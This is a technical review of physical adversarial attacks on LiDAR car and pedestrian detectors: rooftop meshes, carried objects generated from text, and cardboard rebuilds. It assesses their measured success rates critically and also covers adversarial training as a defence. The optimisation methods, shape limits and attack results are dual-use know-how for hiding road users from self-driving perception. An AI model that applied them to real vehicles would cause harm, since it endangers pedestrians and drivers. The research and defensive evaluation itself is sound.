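LiDAR-Adv computed each shape for one placement or a few. Tu and colleagues wanted a universal mesh, a single shape that would hide any small vehicle in any scene. They optimised it over 6,864 cars from KITTI's training scans and tested it on 6,544 from the validation scans. They left out cars with fewer than ten points because their program needs enough points to locate the roof.

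To find the roof, the program fits a complete car model to the car's points. It describes each model by a signed distance function $F$, which gives the distance from any location to the car's surface and equals zero on the surface itself. A short list of numbers $z$ controls the model's shape, and the program picks the list that brings the surface closest to the recorded points $P$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{p \in P} F(p;\, z)^2.$$

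It takes the top 20 cm of the fitted model as the roof, puts the mesh at the centre, and turns it to match the car's heading. It then uses differentiable ray casting, as in LiDAR-Adv, to produce the points that an HDL-64E would record from the mesh.

In LiDAR-Adv, a beam that hits the object loses its original road point, whereas Tu and colleagues add the new points to the scan and keep all the old ones, so a beam can end up with two points. On a real road, the cargo would hide the background behind it and perhaps part of the roof. In their simulation, the car keeps every point it had, so occlusion can't be why a detector misses it.

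The mesh starts as a flattened sphere with 162 vertices and 320 triangles. The following formula limits its size and position:

$$v_i = b \odot \text{sign}(\tilde v_i^0) \odot \sigma\big(|\tilde v_i^0| + \Delta \tilde v_i\big) + c \odot \tanh(\tilde t).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, $\tilde v_i^0$ is the rescaled starting position of vertex $i$, and the optimiser adjusts $\Delta \tilde v_i$ and $\tilde t$. Because $\sigma$ is always between 0 and 1 and $\tanh$ between −1 and 1, every vertex stays within $b = (0.7, 0.7, 0.5)$ metres of the mesh's centre, and the whole mesh can slide by at most $c = (0.1, 0.1, 0)$ metres. The vertical component of $c$ is zero, so the mesh can't sink into the car or hover above it.

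Those limits are half-widths, so the object can be up to 1.4 m long, 1 m tall and 1.4 m wide, which is nearly the width of a small car. A real HDL-64E might not record all of it, because the sensor's highest beam points only 2° above the horizontal. If the sensor is mounted at 1.8 m, that beam is about 2.15 m above the road at a distance of 10 m, while a 1 m object on a 1.5 m roof reaches 2.5 m. The top third of the object would get no points at that distance, and the beam would not reach the very top until the car was about 20 m away.

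### Lowering every plausible box

A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same car and then keeps the best. The attack has to suppress all of them, because any survivor would still reveal the car. To decide which boxes matter, the program uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. A proposal $y$ with confidence $s$ counts if its confidence and its IoU with the true box $y^*$ both exceed 0.1. The loss is

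$$L_{adv} = -\sum_{y,\,s} \text{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1 - s),$$

plus a Laplacian smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.001. For a perfectly placed box, lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the loss from about 2.3 to 0.1.

The main target was PIXOR, a detector that divides the scan into small boxes called voxels and marks each as occupied or empty. These yes-or-no values block gradients, as Apollo's point counts did, so Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the detector's outputs. It keeps the best of 16 candidate meshes and mixes and mutates the others.

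They also attacked a version of PIXOR that shares each point among neighbouring voxels by its distance from their centres. LiDAR-Adv used similar sharing to approximate Apollo, which left a mismatch with the real system. This version of PIXOR does the sharing itself, so the gradients are exact. The genetic algorithm still did about as well as the gradient-based attack on it, while Cao and colleagues' genetic search hid their traffic cone only 9% of the time. The loose limits on the rooftop mesh probably explain much of the difference, because they give a search without gradients far more shapes that could work.

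### What the 80% measures

Tu and colleagues report an 80% success rate overall, with 77.3% for the standard PIXOR and 80.9% for the density version. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the car without the mesh but not with it. A car counts as found if an output box has an IoU above 0.7 with the true box, seen from above.

This strict threshold makes it easier for the attack to count as a success. Suppose a car is 4 m long and 1.6 m wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 30 cm too far to one side. The IoU is $1.3/1.9$, or 0.68, so the car counts as hidden even though a planning system would still receive a detection of a car there. The group also plotted detection rates over a range of thresholds, and the mesh lowered them considerably, but the 80% figure alone doesn't separate missing boxes from misplaced ones.

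All of these are resampling tests. Tu and colleagues write in their conclusion that an attacker could 3D print the mesh and put it on any vehicle, but they do not report printing or scanning such an object.

### Results by detector and input

The group also attacked PointRCNN, which works on the raw points, and PointPillars, which sorts them into vertical columns and runs a small PointNet on each. Each row of the table shows how often each of four meshes made one detector miss the car, and the column headings give the detector for which the group computed each mesh.

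| Detector under attack | Mesh for PIXOR | Mesh for PIXOR, density | Mesh for PointRCNN | Mesh for PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR, density | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillars | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

PointRCNN was much harder to fool than the others, even with a mesh computed for it. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because it proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car with many points produces too many proposals to suppress. Their maps of the results fit this explanation, with success against PointRCNN close to zero near the sensor and rising with distance, as cars received fewer points. The attack therefore works on this detector partly because of low point counts.

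Nearby cars were the easiest to hide from the density version of PIXOR, but the hardest to hide with binary voxels. The group guesses that when voxels record density, one holding many points gives the attacker finer control over its value, whereas adding points to an occupied binary voxel changes nothing.

The input format also affects robustness. When Tu and colleagues replaced PIXOR's voxels with the columns used by PointPillars and kept the main network and training unchanged, the detector became significantly more robust. They conclude that a network is less vulnerable to an object on the roof if it processes individual points before merging them by height.

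Rooftop meshes also transferred well between separately trained copies of the same detector. A mesh computed for one PIXOR model hid 53.9% of cars from a second, trained from different starting weights, and a mesh computed for the second hid 73.5% from the first. Xiang and colleagues' point shifts fooled a second PointNet only 5.5% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits Mesh Attack's results, in which its larger distortions often transferred better than ε-ISO's.

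### Spheres, sofas and canoes

The simplest control was the starting shape, a smooth sphere with the same size limits. On the density version of PIXOR, it lowered the detection rate much less than the optimised mesh did. Tu and colleagues show this as curves and don't give a success rate for the sphere. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, later ran the same control on newer detectors.

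For a more informative comparison with ordinary cargo, the group put 3D models of six common objects on the roof and measured how many cars PIXOR no longer detected. They then let the optimiser turn each object freely, slide it by up to 10 cm and move its vertices by up to 3 cm. The last two columns of the table show results against detectors retrained to resist the attack, using the methods described below.

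| Object on the roof | Untouched | Optimised | Optimised, after training on random shapes | Optimised, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
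| Free shape | not given | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |

An untouched object hid about 21% of cars on average, and optimisation raised this to 48%. Ordinary cargo therefore accounts for a little under half of the optimised objects' success rate. For a chair, optimisation raised the rate from 14.1% to 23.3%.

Some or all of the gain from optimisation may come from rotating the object rather than reshaping it, since the optimiser could do both. A couch lying across the roof gives the LiDAR a different outline from one lying along it. Tu and colleagues don't report a test with rotation alone. If rotation produced most of the gain, an attacker could strap an ordinary couch to the roof at the right angle instead of 3D-printing a modified one.

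A 3 cm displacement is also about the size of the range errors of a factory-calibrated HDL-64E, so a real scan might preserve only the broader deformations. A PointNet classifier could still recognise the optimised objects, labelling them correctly between 92.3% and 99.9% of the time, about as often as the originals.

### Random shapes and a detector with a camera

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) provides another control, using meshes of random shape and colour. Its detector combines LiDAR and camera data in a single network, a kind of system that MSF-ADV did not test. The tests used KITTI and Xenith, a set of scans recorded by self-driving cars in North American cities and containing 77,818 vehicles. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the detector then missed, again at an IoU of 0.7 and with no printed meshes.

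| Detector and rooftop mesh | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and camera, random mesh | 5.68% | 5.06% |
| LiDAR and camera, mesh optimised through the LiDAR input | 7.99% | 9.52% |
| LiDAR and camera, mesh optimised through the image | 26.06% | 42.81% |
| LiDAR and camera, mesh optimised through both | 32.76% | 43.15% |
| LiDAR only, mesh optimised through the LiDAR input | 31.85% | 23.80% |

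On the combined detector, optimising the mesh through the detector's LiDAR input added only two to four percentage points to the effect of a random mesh. Most of the attack's success came through the camera, where the mesh's colours also matter. Adding a camera therefore protected the detector against a pure LiDAR attack but gave the attacker a more vulnerable input.

The LiDAR-only rates are also far below PIXOR's 77.3%, even though the mesh used against the LiDAR-only detector could be slightly larger, up to 1.6 m across. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal. The tables don't include a random mesh tested against the LiDAR-only detector, so we can't tell how much of its 31.85% or 23.80% depended on optimising the mesh.

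### Training the detector on strange cargo

KITTI contains few cars with anything on the roof, so PIXOR had little training in detecting cars that carry cargo there. Tu and colleagues tried two ways of correcting this. One was data augmentation, in which a program puts a random closed mesh on one random car in every training scene. It builds the mesh by scattering between 50 and 200 points, filling the space between them with tetrahedra, and removing up to 300 tetrahedra from the outside. The defender needs no knowledge of the attack to do this.

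Adversarial training uses adversarial meshes instead of random ones. Fully optimizing a mesh for every training step would take too long, so the program alternates between one small improvement to the mesh and one update of the detector. Every 30 steps, it starts again with a new random mesh.

The group then computed new meshes against the retrained detectors, which is a fairer test than reusing the old ones. The attack's success rate with a free shape fell from 77.3% to 14.4% after augmentation and to 10.8% after adversarial training. Neither method reduced accuracy much on ordinary scans. The detector's average precision, which accounts for both missed cars and false alarms, was 74.37 before retraining, 74.92 with augmentation and 73.97 with adversarial training.

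The augmentation result suggests that the original attack had mainly exploited PIXOR's unfamiliarity with rooftop cargo. Training on random shapes removed most of the effect of the attacker's optimisation, even though those shapes contain no information about it. For all six common objects, the optimised version hid a smaller share of cars from the augmented detector than the untouched version had hidden from the original one. The optimised couch, for example, hid 12.4% of cars after augmentation, while the untouched couch had hidden 23.3% before it. The remaining successes, roughly 5% to 20% across both defences, may reflect a different weakness, or cars with so few points that any disturbance can hide them.

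Adversarial training also worked on the combined LiDAR and camera detector. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, the share of cars hidden on Xenith fell from 43.15% to 7.83%, and to 3.57% with extra layers that suppress noise in the network's image features. The paper warns that such training may not protect against kinds of attack it didn't include.

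### What makes a pedestrian hard to detect

*OBJVanish* begins with a study of which changes to a pedestrian affect detection. The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a simulated sensor configured like KITTI's. They prepared 100 objects, of which fifty were single pedestrians with altered topology and connectivity (how the parts of a surface join up) or altered intensity (the strength of the echo). The other fifty combined a pedestrian with various objects.

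Changing a single pedestrian didn't have a consistent effect across detectors. Combining a pedestrian with objects had a stronger effect on most detectors, which suggests that large additions work better than changes to the surface. The combination also makes the effect of optimisation harder to isolate, because a large object partly hides the person holding it.

To measure the effect of hiding directly, the researchers ran a separate test in which they covered a pedestrian's feet, torso or head with plain cubes that hadn't been optimised to fool a detector. The average attack success rate across six detectors was 80.4% with the torso covered, 78.1% with the feet covered and 52.3% with the head covered. The cubes also added points of their own, so the test doesn't separate the effect of losing body points from any confusion the cubes caused.

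### Steering a text-to-3D generator

*OBJVanish* searches over written descriptions instead of moving vertices. A text-to-3D generator, a neural network that stays fixed during the search, turns each description into a 3D model. Each description combines a verb, an object and a position, as in a person pushing a wheelchair in front of the body. The published lists contain seven verbs, 13 objects and eight positions, which give 728 combinations.

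Words can't change by small amounts, so the optimiser can't follow a gradient through them. The program therefore converts each complete description $i$ into an array of numbers $E_i$, called an embedding, and gives the generator a weighted mixture:

$$E = \sum_i w_i E_i.$$

The weights can change gradually. At each of the search's 300 steps, the generator produces a model from the mixture, and the program adds it to a scene and runs the detector. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the detector's confidence in any box around the pedestrian. A mathematical technique pushes the weights towards a single verb, object and position, so that the result still corresponds to a readable description.

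This restricts the attack to shapes the generator is likely to produce, which is why the results resemble people carrying things instead of spiky blobs. But the output doesn't always match the description. In the published failures, an object appears in the wrong place or the model looks inconsistent from different sides. The same description can also produce different models on different runs.

### Results in the CARLA simulator

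OBJVanish counts an attack as successful only if the detector outputs no box, or if the IoU with the true box is below 0.1. This is stricter than Tu and colleagues' rule, under which a box with an IoU of 0.68 counted as a miss. The definition doesn't mention labels, so it is unclear whether an attack has succeeded if the detector puts a box marked "cyclist" around a person with a wheelchair, although a car would presumably still brake.

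*OBJVanish* reports a 94.6% success rate against PointRCNN in CARLA, compared with 79.3% for its own version of the attack by Tu and colleagues. The original rooftop mesh hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN, so the 79.3% must come from a substantially different test.

The comparison between descriptions is more useful for judging the optimisation. The researchers computed each attack for PointRCNN and averaged its success over all six detectors. The next table compares these results with those for the cubes.

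| Change to the pedestrian | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cube over the head | 52.3% |
| Plain cube over the feet | 78.1% |
| Plain cube over the torso | 80.4% |
| Object from a random description | 71.0% |
| Optimised verb only | 62.8% |
| Optimised verb and object | 77.3% |
| Optimised verb, object and position | 87.7% |

Random descriptions succeeded 71.0% of the time, and the full optimisation added about 17 percentage points. Optimising only the verb did worse than choosing at random. A plain cube over the torso came within about seven points of the full method, though the cubes and descriptions may not have been tested in identical scenes. Success rates also varied between detectors, with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points for the full method.

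These figures suggest that occlusion and unusual outlines are the main causes, and that optimisation improves the choice of object and where to hold it. There are only 728 descriptions, so a program could try them all and keep the best as a control. This would show whether the gradient search finds anything that trial and error would miss.

### People carrying objects past a real LiDAR

*OBJVanish* includes a test with a real LiDAR sensor but no 3D print, because the researchers considered human-sized prints too difficult and expensive. Instead, they approximated the optimised shapes with real objects from their list, such as umbrellas and backpacks, so the LiDAR did not scan the exact shapes.

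The researchers ran the test on a closed driving site, using a parked car fitted with an RS-Ruby, a 128-beam LiDAR. Five people took part, one of them carrying the adversarial object, and the researchers evaluated ten poses. They also collected about 5,000 frames to retrain the detectors on local scans. The table summarises the published success rates. In the baseline, a person walked slowly towards the car in sunshine. Each other row changes one condition.

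| Condition | Average of six detectors | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 128 beams | 86.5% | 81.6% to 90.6% |
| 64 beams | 89.0% | 85.2% to 95.0% |
| 32 beams | 93.6% | 90.6% to 96.2% |
| Walking across the car's path | 78.8% | 72.0% to 83.2% |
| Cloudy weather | 86.6% | 82.8% to 92.8% |
| Walking fast | 86.2% | 81.4% to 91.5% |

The attack succeeded more often with fewer beams, so a shortage of points helps it. With 32 beams, even a person carrying nothing may be hard to detect at some distances. The paper names only the 128-beam sensor and doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the other two settings.

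Walking across the car's path lowered the success rate by almost eight percentage points. Occlusion could explain this drop, because an object held in front of the body covers much of a person facing the car but less of someone seen from the side. Weather and walking speed made little difference to the averages.

The results cover only ten poses at one site. More importantly, the table has no row for the same people walking without an object, or carrying the same objects in random poses. Random descriptions succeeded 71.0% of the time in simulation. If random poses did equally well with the real sensor, optimisation would account for only about 16 of the 86.5 percentage points.

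## From simulation to a real sensor: AE-Morpher and a 2025 re-test

The road test in *OBJVanish* used everyday objects instead of its computed shapes, so it can't show how well a computed shape works against a real LiDAR. Two other groups studied the move from simulation to a real sensor. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AE-Morpher*, examined why adversarial objects lose their effect in front of a real sensor, and rebuilt the objects' surfaces in response. A year later, Cheng and colleagues set up a common test procedure for objects on car roofs, used it to rerun the attack by Tu and colleagues, and printed an object of their own.

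### Why the scan differs from the attacker's points

This kind of attack is computed for a particular set of points that fools the detector. Zhu and colleagues compared such sets with the points a LiDAR recorded from the same objects and found that the two often differed considerably. They attribute the difference to the combination of sparse beams and a jagged surface. The attack changes the mesh at its vertices, but the beams mostly land on the triangles in between. Because the surface is jagged, a beam that narrowly misses a vertex can return a very different range.

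Suppose a beam lands a distance $s$ away from the intended vertex, on a surface tilted by an angle $\beta$ from facing the sensor. The error in depth is then about

$$\Delta r \approx s\,\tan\beta.$$

At 15 m, the rows of an HDL-64E are about 11 cm apart, so a beam can miss a vertex by up to 5.5 cm vertically. This would cause a depth error of up to 9.5 cm on the side of a spike tilted by 60°, but none on a flat patch facing the sensor.

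The group checked this idea on a desk by moving a LiDAR back and forth in front of a plastic figurine and then a box. The figurine's point cloud changed a lot, while the box's hardly changed. This matches the formula's prediction, but neither object was adversarial, and the paper shows the difference only in pictures and does not report a measurement of it.

The claim about vertices depends on how the attack was computed. Tu's group cast beams at the mesh's triangles, so their optimiser worked with points between the vertices. Zhu's group describes a rendering step that uses some of the mesh's own vertices as the points. An object optimised that way would do badly in any ordinary scan, including a simulated one. The paper says that the original objects basically follow Tu's method, which leaves open whether they shared this weakness.

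### Flat surfaces in place of scattered vertices

AE-Morpher starts from a finished adversarial object and works in four steps.

1. A program simulates scans of the object from several distances, nudging it slightly each time. At each distance it keeps the scan that fools the detector with the fewest points, and it collects the vertices behind all these scans.
2. It replaces each of these vertices with a flat rectangle facing the sensor, so that a beam landing near the vertex returns the same depth.
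3. It joins neighbouring rectangles into a folded strip, gives the strip some thickness, and stacks the strips in layers.
4. It reduces the height of the layers to make the object less conspicuous, at some cost in reliability.

In the experiments, the group set the width of the rectangles to zero because LiDAR points are closer together horizontally than vertically. Each rectangle then becomes a vertical edge, and a layer looks like a folding screen. A beam can shift up or down within a layer without changing the depth, but if it shifts sideways, it lands on a slanted panel between two edges and the depth changes. This version therefore corrects mainly for vertical misses.

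(The spacing that the paper gives to justify this choice, 17 cm by 49 cm at about 6 m, is roughly ten times too large for an HDL-64E. The figures were probably meant to be 1.7 and 4.9 cm. The ratio between them is about right, and the choice depends only on the ratio.)

Expectation over transformation attacks the same problem from the other end. It looks for a shape that works on average over many conditions, and accepts that the scans will differ from each other. AE-Morpher takes a set of points $p$ that already fools the detector and looks for a new mesh $M'$ whose scans stay close to it:

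$$\text{scan}_t(M') \approx p \quad \text{for most conditions } t.$$

Zhu and colleagues argue that expectation over transformation was designed for images and can make the optimisation hard to complete, whereas AE-Morpher modifies the output of other attacks without changing their optimisation. They didn't run a version with expectation over transformation for comparison, although it had helped MSF-ADV considerably in simulation. An attacker could use both approaches, which already overlap because AE-Morpher samples several distances and small shifts when it chooses its vertices.

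### Before and after rebuilding, in a simulator

The comparisons between original and rebuilt objects are all resampling tests. The group used SVL, the driving simulator formerly called LGSVL, with a simulated 64-laser sensor. For each of two detectors, they computed 200 objects that hid a car in a digital test at 15 m, attached each one to the back of a car in the simulator, and counted how many still hid it.

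| Detector and object | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars, rebuilt | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN, original | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN, rebuilt | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

About half of the objects had stopped working before they were tested with a real sensor, even at the distance for which they had been computed. As with the GeoA3 prints, some of these objects may have passed the first test by luck.

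Rebuilding recovered much of the loss at 14 and 15 m but very little at 10 and 16 m. On PointPillars, the success rate of the rebuilt objects fell from 84% to 41% when the car was one metre farther away. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that flat surfaces make an object robust to changes in distance.

The attack appears much more successful in the tests with a moving car. The simulator drove a car running Apollo 7.0, with Apollo's version of PointPillars, to within 2 m of the target car, either from straight behind or in the next lane. The success rate is the share of frames in which Apollo failed to detect the target car. The next table gives averages over five objects and adds the two real-LiDAR tests described below.

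| Approach | Test | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, from 10 m | Resampling | 59.2% | 97.9% |
| Straight, from 15 m | Resampling | 66.4% | 88.2% |
| Straight, from 20 m | Resampling | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| Next lane, from 10 m (19° at the start) | Resampling | 61.1% | 84.8% |
| Next lane, from 15 m (13° at the start) | Resampling | 59.0% | 82.8% |
| Next lane, from 20 m (10° at the start) | Resampling | 61.5% | 85.2% |
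| Object on the roof, from about 12 m | LiDAR | not tested | 71.4% |
| Object on the trunk lid, from 12 m to 3 m | LiDAR | not tested | 80.8% |

The abstract gives an average gain of 38.64 percentage points, but that figure covers only the shortest approach. The average gain for the straight approach from 20 m was 15.7 points. The paper doesn't explain how the group picked the five objects, and success rates near 90% suggest that they weren't typical of the 200 in the stationary test.

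The originals are also an easy baseline to beat. Seen from behind, they covered 2.8 square metres on average, about as much as the rear of a car and twice the maximum under Tu's size limits. Their meshes weren't closed, and a commercial printing program rejected the one the group checked. The paper reports a self-intersection ratio of 1,987.5% for that mesh and 0.46% for MSF-ADV. It defines the ratio as the share of triangles that cross others, but a share can't exceed 100%, so the first figure probably means an average of about 20 crossings per triangle. Rebuilding clearly improves on a very tangled mesh, but it's unknown how much it would help a smooth one.

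Rebuilding shrank the objects to about 0.9 square metres, a third of their original size. When the group limited the size during optimisation instead, the objects no longer fooled the detector, so size limits alone don't explain the gain. But the simulator tests didn't include an ordinary object of the same size, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 86% to 98% depended on an adversarial shape. According to the project page *ae morpher*, the car stopped behind the target when there was no object, slowed down noticeably with the original object, and crashed with the rebuilt one.

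### Cardboard objects and a 16-laser sensor

For the LiDAR tests, Zhu and colleagues cut the rebuilt objects from cardboard, so the results apply to a computed shape but not to a 3D print. They moved a 16-laser RS-LiDAR-16 slowly towards a parked car and fed the recordings to the PointPillars detector. The detector missed a Toyota Levin in 71.4% of frames at night with the object on its roof, and an Aion S in 80.8% of frames by day with an object on its trunk lid.

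In the night test's control, with plain cardboard on the roof, the detector found the car every time. The same material should return similar echoes, so neither the cardboard itself nor the presence of cargo explains the misses. The paper doesn't report whether the plain piece had the same size and outline, and it reports no control for the daytime test. It also doesn't give the number of frames, so a miss rate of 71.4% could be five misses in seven frames or 500 in 700.

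Nobody scanned an original object with the real sensor, so the benefit of rebuilding hasn't been measured physically. This may be because the originals have tangled surfaces, and a mesh that isn't closed can't be built without repairs that would change its shape.

The sensor's geometry also raises a doubt about the explanation. The rows of an RS-LiDAR-16 are 2° apart, which is 42 cm at 12 m. The cardboard layers were about 14 cm tall at night and 18 cm by day. A row of beams is certain to hit a layer only within about 4 m of the sensor, or 5 m for the taller layers. For most of the approach, the scan must have skipped some of the layers. The detector still missed the car in most frames, so the attack's success can't have depended on the LiDAR recording the full planned shape. Perhaps one or two rows from the folded surface were enough to make PointPillars miss the car, since it had only a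 few rows from the car at that range.

The difference between simulation and reality ranges from about 5 to 27 percentage points, depending on which rates one compares. The group suggests three reasons. Gravity and weak adhesive kept them from putting the objects in the best positions. The real scenes were busier, with moving cars and people, and had about 450,000 LiDAR points, compared with 7,000 in the simulator. The real sensor also had a quarter as many lasers as the simulated one.

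The point counts can't both describe single scans. Sixteen lasers with a horizontal spacing of 0.2° give at most 28,800 points per turn, so the larger count must combine many turns. The effect of using fewer lasers is also uncertain. In the road test of *OBJVanish*, success rose as the number of lasers fell, so fewer lasers may have helped the cardboard objects by putting fewer points on the car, even though they also put fewer on the objects. The sensor, car, placement and scene all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The group suggests that taller layers explain the higher success rate in the daytime test, but the car and the object's position also differed.

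### A common procedure for rooftop objects

Cheng and colleagues were less concerned with making an attack stronger than with making attacks comparable. Few groups had shared code or full descriptions of their set-ups, and different hardware made published results hard to reproduce. Their framework treats an attack as a set of interchangeable parts:

$$\min_{M}\;\sum_{P}\; L\big(f,\; G(P, M, t)\big) + \lambda\,\phi(M).$$

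$P$ is a recorded scan, $M$ is the mesh, and $t$ is the mesh's position and orientation. The function $G$ adds the mesh to the scan by ray casting, $f$ is the detector, $L$ is low when the detector misses the car, and $\phi$ is a Laplacian smoothness penalty. A researcher studies one part by replacing it and keeping the others fixed.

For their own tests, they copied most of Tu's set-up, including the starting sphere, the size limits and the position on the roof. They used 25,844 KITTI cars with more than ten points each, and simulated only the top ten beams of an HDL-64E, the ones that can reach a roof. They set the echo strength of every point to zero so only the shape could affect the detectors.

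The loss was the part they varied most. One version reduces the overlap (IoU) between the predicted boxes and the true box, which pushes the boxes out of place. Another reduces the detector's confidence $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the raw score and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For detectors that propose boxes and then refine them in a second stage, they recommend the product

$$L = \sum \text{IoU}\cdot\sigma(s),$$

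because the logarithm in Tu's loss works poorly once the confidence is close to 1. They also tried the raw score $s$ in place of $\sigma(s)$.

Their success rate is the relative drop in average precision. If $p_o$ is a detector's precision on ordinary scans and $p_a$ its precision with the object in place,

$$\text{success} = \frac{p_o - p_a}{p_o}.$$

On PointPillars, the success rate of 44.3% is the relative drop in precision, from 77.6 to 43.2, not the share of cars that the detector missed.

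### What changed the results most

The results depended heavily on the detector and on the method of comparing boxes. The group computed every rate twice, with 3D boxes and with bird's-eye-view boxes, both at an IoU of 0.7. The unoptimised sphere lowered PointPillars' precision by 26.3% with 3D boxes but by only 7.1% with bird's-eye-view boxes.

A likely reason is that the sphere makes the car look taller. If a detector finds a car 1.5 m tall but draws a box 2.2 m tall to include the sphere, that box and the car's true box match exactly from above. Their 3D overlap is only $1.5/2.2$, or 0.68, so the car counts as a miss even though the detector found it. The 3D rates therefore overstate how many cars disappeared.

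The effect of the loss function depended on the detector. For PointRCNN, the 3D success rate ranged from 23.6% to 38.4%, and losses aimed at the confidence usually did better than the loss aimed at the box's position. For Voxel R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2021, every loss gave between 29.8% and 30.6%. Larger starting spheres worked better, especially against PointPillars. Plain gradient descent did at least as well as Adam, the optimiser that Tu's group had used, but its best step size was a hundred times larger for PointRCNN than for three of the other detectors.

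### The earlier attack under equal conditions

The next table gives the white-box results of the resampling tests on KITTI, measured with 3D boxes. The last column is for the version with $\sigma(s)$.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Attack by Tu and colleagues | Attack by Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.0% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 35.2% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
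| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% |

A plain sphere achieves more than half of the best result on PointPillars, PV-RCNN and SECOND. On PV-RCNN, Tu's method did worse than the sphere it started from, so it wasn't optimised properly for that detector, possibly because of its settings. Cheng and colleagues kept Tu's original learning rate for all five detectors but chose the best step size for their own attack on each one. This tuning could explain part of their attack's advantage.

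The white-box results also fall short of what is possible. A mesh computed for PointRCNN lowered PointPillars' precision by 57.3%, more than any mesh the group reported for PointPillars itself. An optimiser with full access to a detector should be able to find a mesh at least as effective as one computed for a different detector.

The group tested whether the shapes depended on KITTI by using scans from the CARLA simulator. Against PointPillars, their attack still beat Tu's, at 72.4% to 66.6%. The results for the other four detectors are less favourable to optimisation.

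| Detector, CARLA scans | Plain sphere | Attack by Tu and colleagues | Attack by Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 48.3% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 41.2% | 27.9% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 32.0% | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 47.0% | 41.3% | 46.1% |

On three of these four detectors, the plain sphere did at least as well as the optimised shapes. This suggests that any large object on the roof lowers these detectors' precision, and that any benefit from optimising the shapes on KITTI was lost in the new environment, even though both sets of scans came from real or simulated 64-laser sensors. This reading fits the three detectors better than the group's conclusion that its meshes transfer well between datasets.

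All the rates are higher than on KITTI, partly because the CARLA scans have no labeled boxes and the group used the detector's boxes from the untouched scans as ground truth. Any change in the detector's output then lowers its score, even a small shift that a human annotator would accept.

Optimisation did help against PointPillars in four CARLA driving scenarios, such as following a car or having one cut in. The table shows the average precision across the four scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the noisy version, the group added random errors to the scans.

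| Object on the roof | Clean scans | Noisy scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Plain sphere | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Attack by Tu and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Attack by Cheng and colleagues, with $\sigma(s)$ | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Noise made every object more effective and more than tripled the effect of the plain sphere. If that held for real sensors, imperfect scans would strengthen the attack instead of weakening it. But the noise also improved the detection of ordinary cars in three of the four scenarios, a strange result that the paper doesn't explain. The size of the noise is also uncertain. If its standard deviation of 0.2 is in metres, it would be roughly ten times the claimed error of an HDL-64E.

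### The printed object and the small car

Cheng and colleagues also printed one of their simulated objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They say this showed that the object is effective in the real world. Their evidence is a figure showing the scene and the resulting point cloud next to a simulated version.

The paper doesn't name the sensor or the detector, and it gives no success rate, number of frames or distance for this test. It also doesn't report a scan of the small car with a plain sphere on it, which matters because the sphere alone had such a large effect in simulation. A detector trained on full-size cars might also perform poorly on a small one regardless of what is attached, and the paper doesn't explain how the group dealt with the difference in scale. The test shows that such an object can be printed and scanned by a LiDAR, but it doesn't measure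 a gap between simulation and reality.

The group left real-world tests out of its formal procedure because they are expensive, complicated and hard to standardise. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the framework makes simulated results reproducible and does not yet help reproduce physical ones.

### Shared explanations for failure

Both groups say the usual smoothness penalties aren't enough, but for different reasons. Zhu and colleagues point out that some were designed for dense scans, where a program can judge smoothness from many nearby points. Cheng and colleagues object that size limits and a Laplacian penalty don't capture whether an object could exist. The tangled originals in *AE-Morpher* support both complaints.

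Attacks also succeeded more often with taller layers in *AE-Morpher* and with larger starting spheres in the 2025 study. In the 2025 study, meshes that covered more area when seen from above also transferred better to other detectors. Both papers describe differences between sensors as an obstacle, since a shape fitted to one beam pattern may not suit another.

The two papers disagree about whether simulation can stand in for physical tests. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it can, but in *AE-Morpher*, roughly half of the original objects failed when moved from a digital test to a simulator, and success fell further with a real sensor. Only *AE-Morpher* reports physical success rates, so its evidence should count for more here, even though it comes from two cardboard objects.

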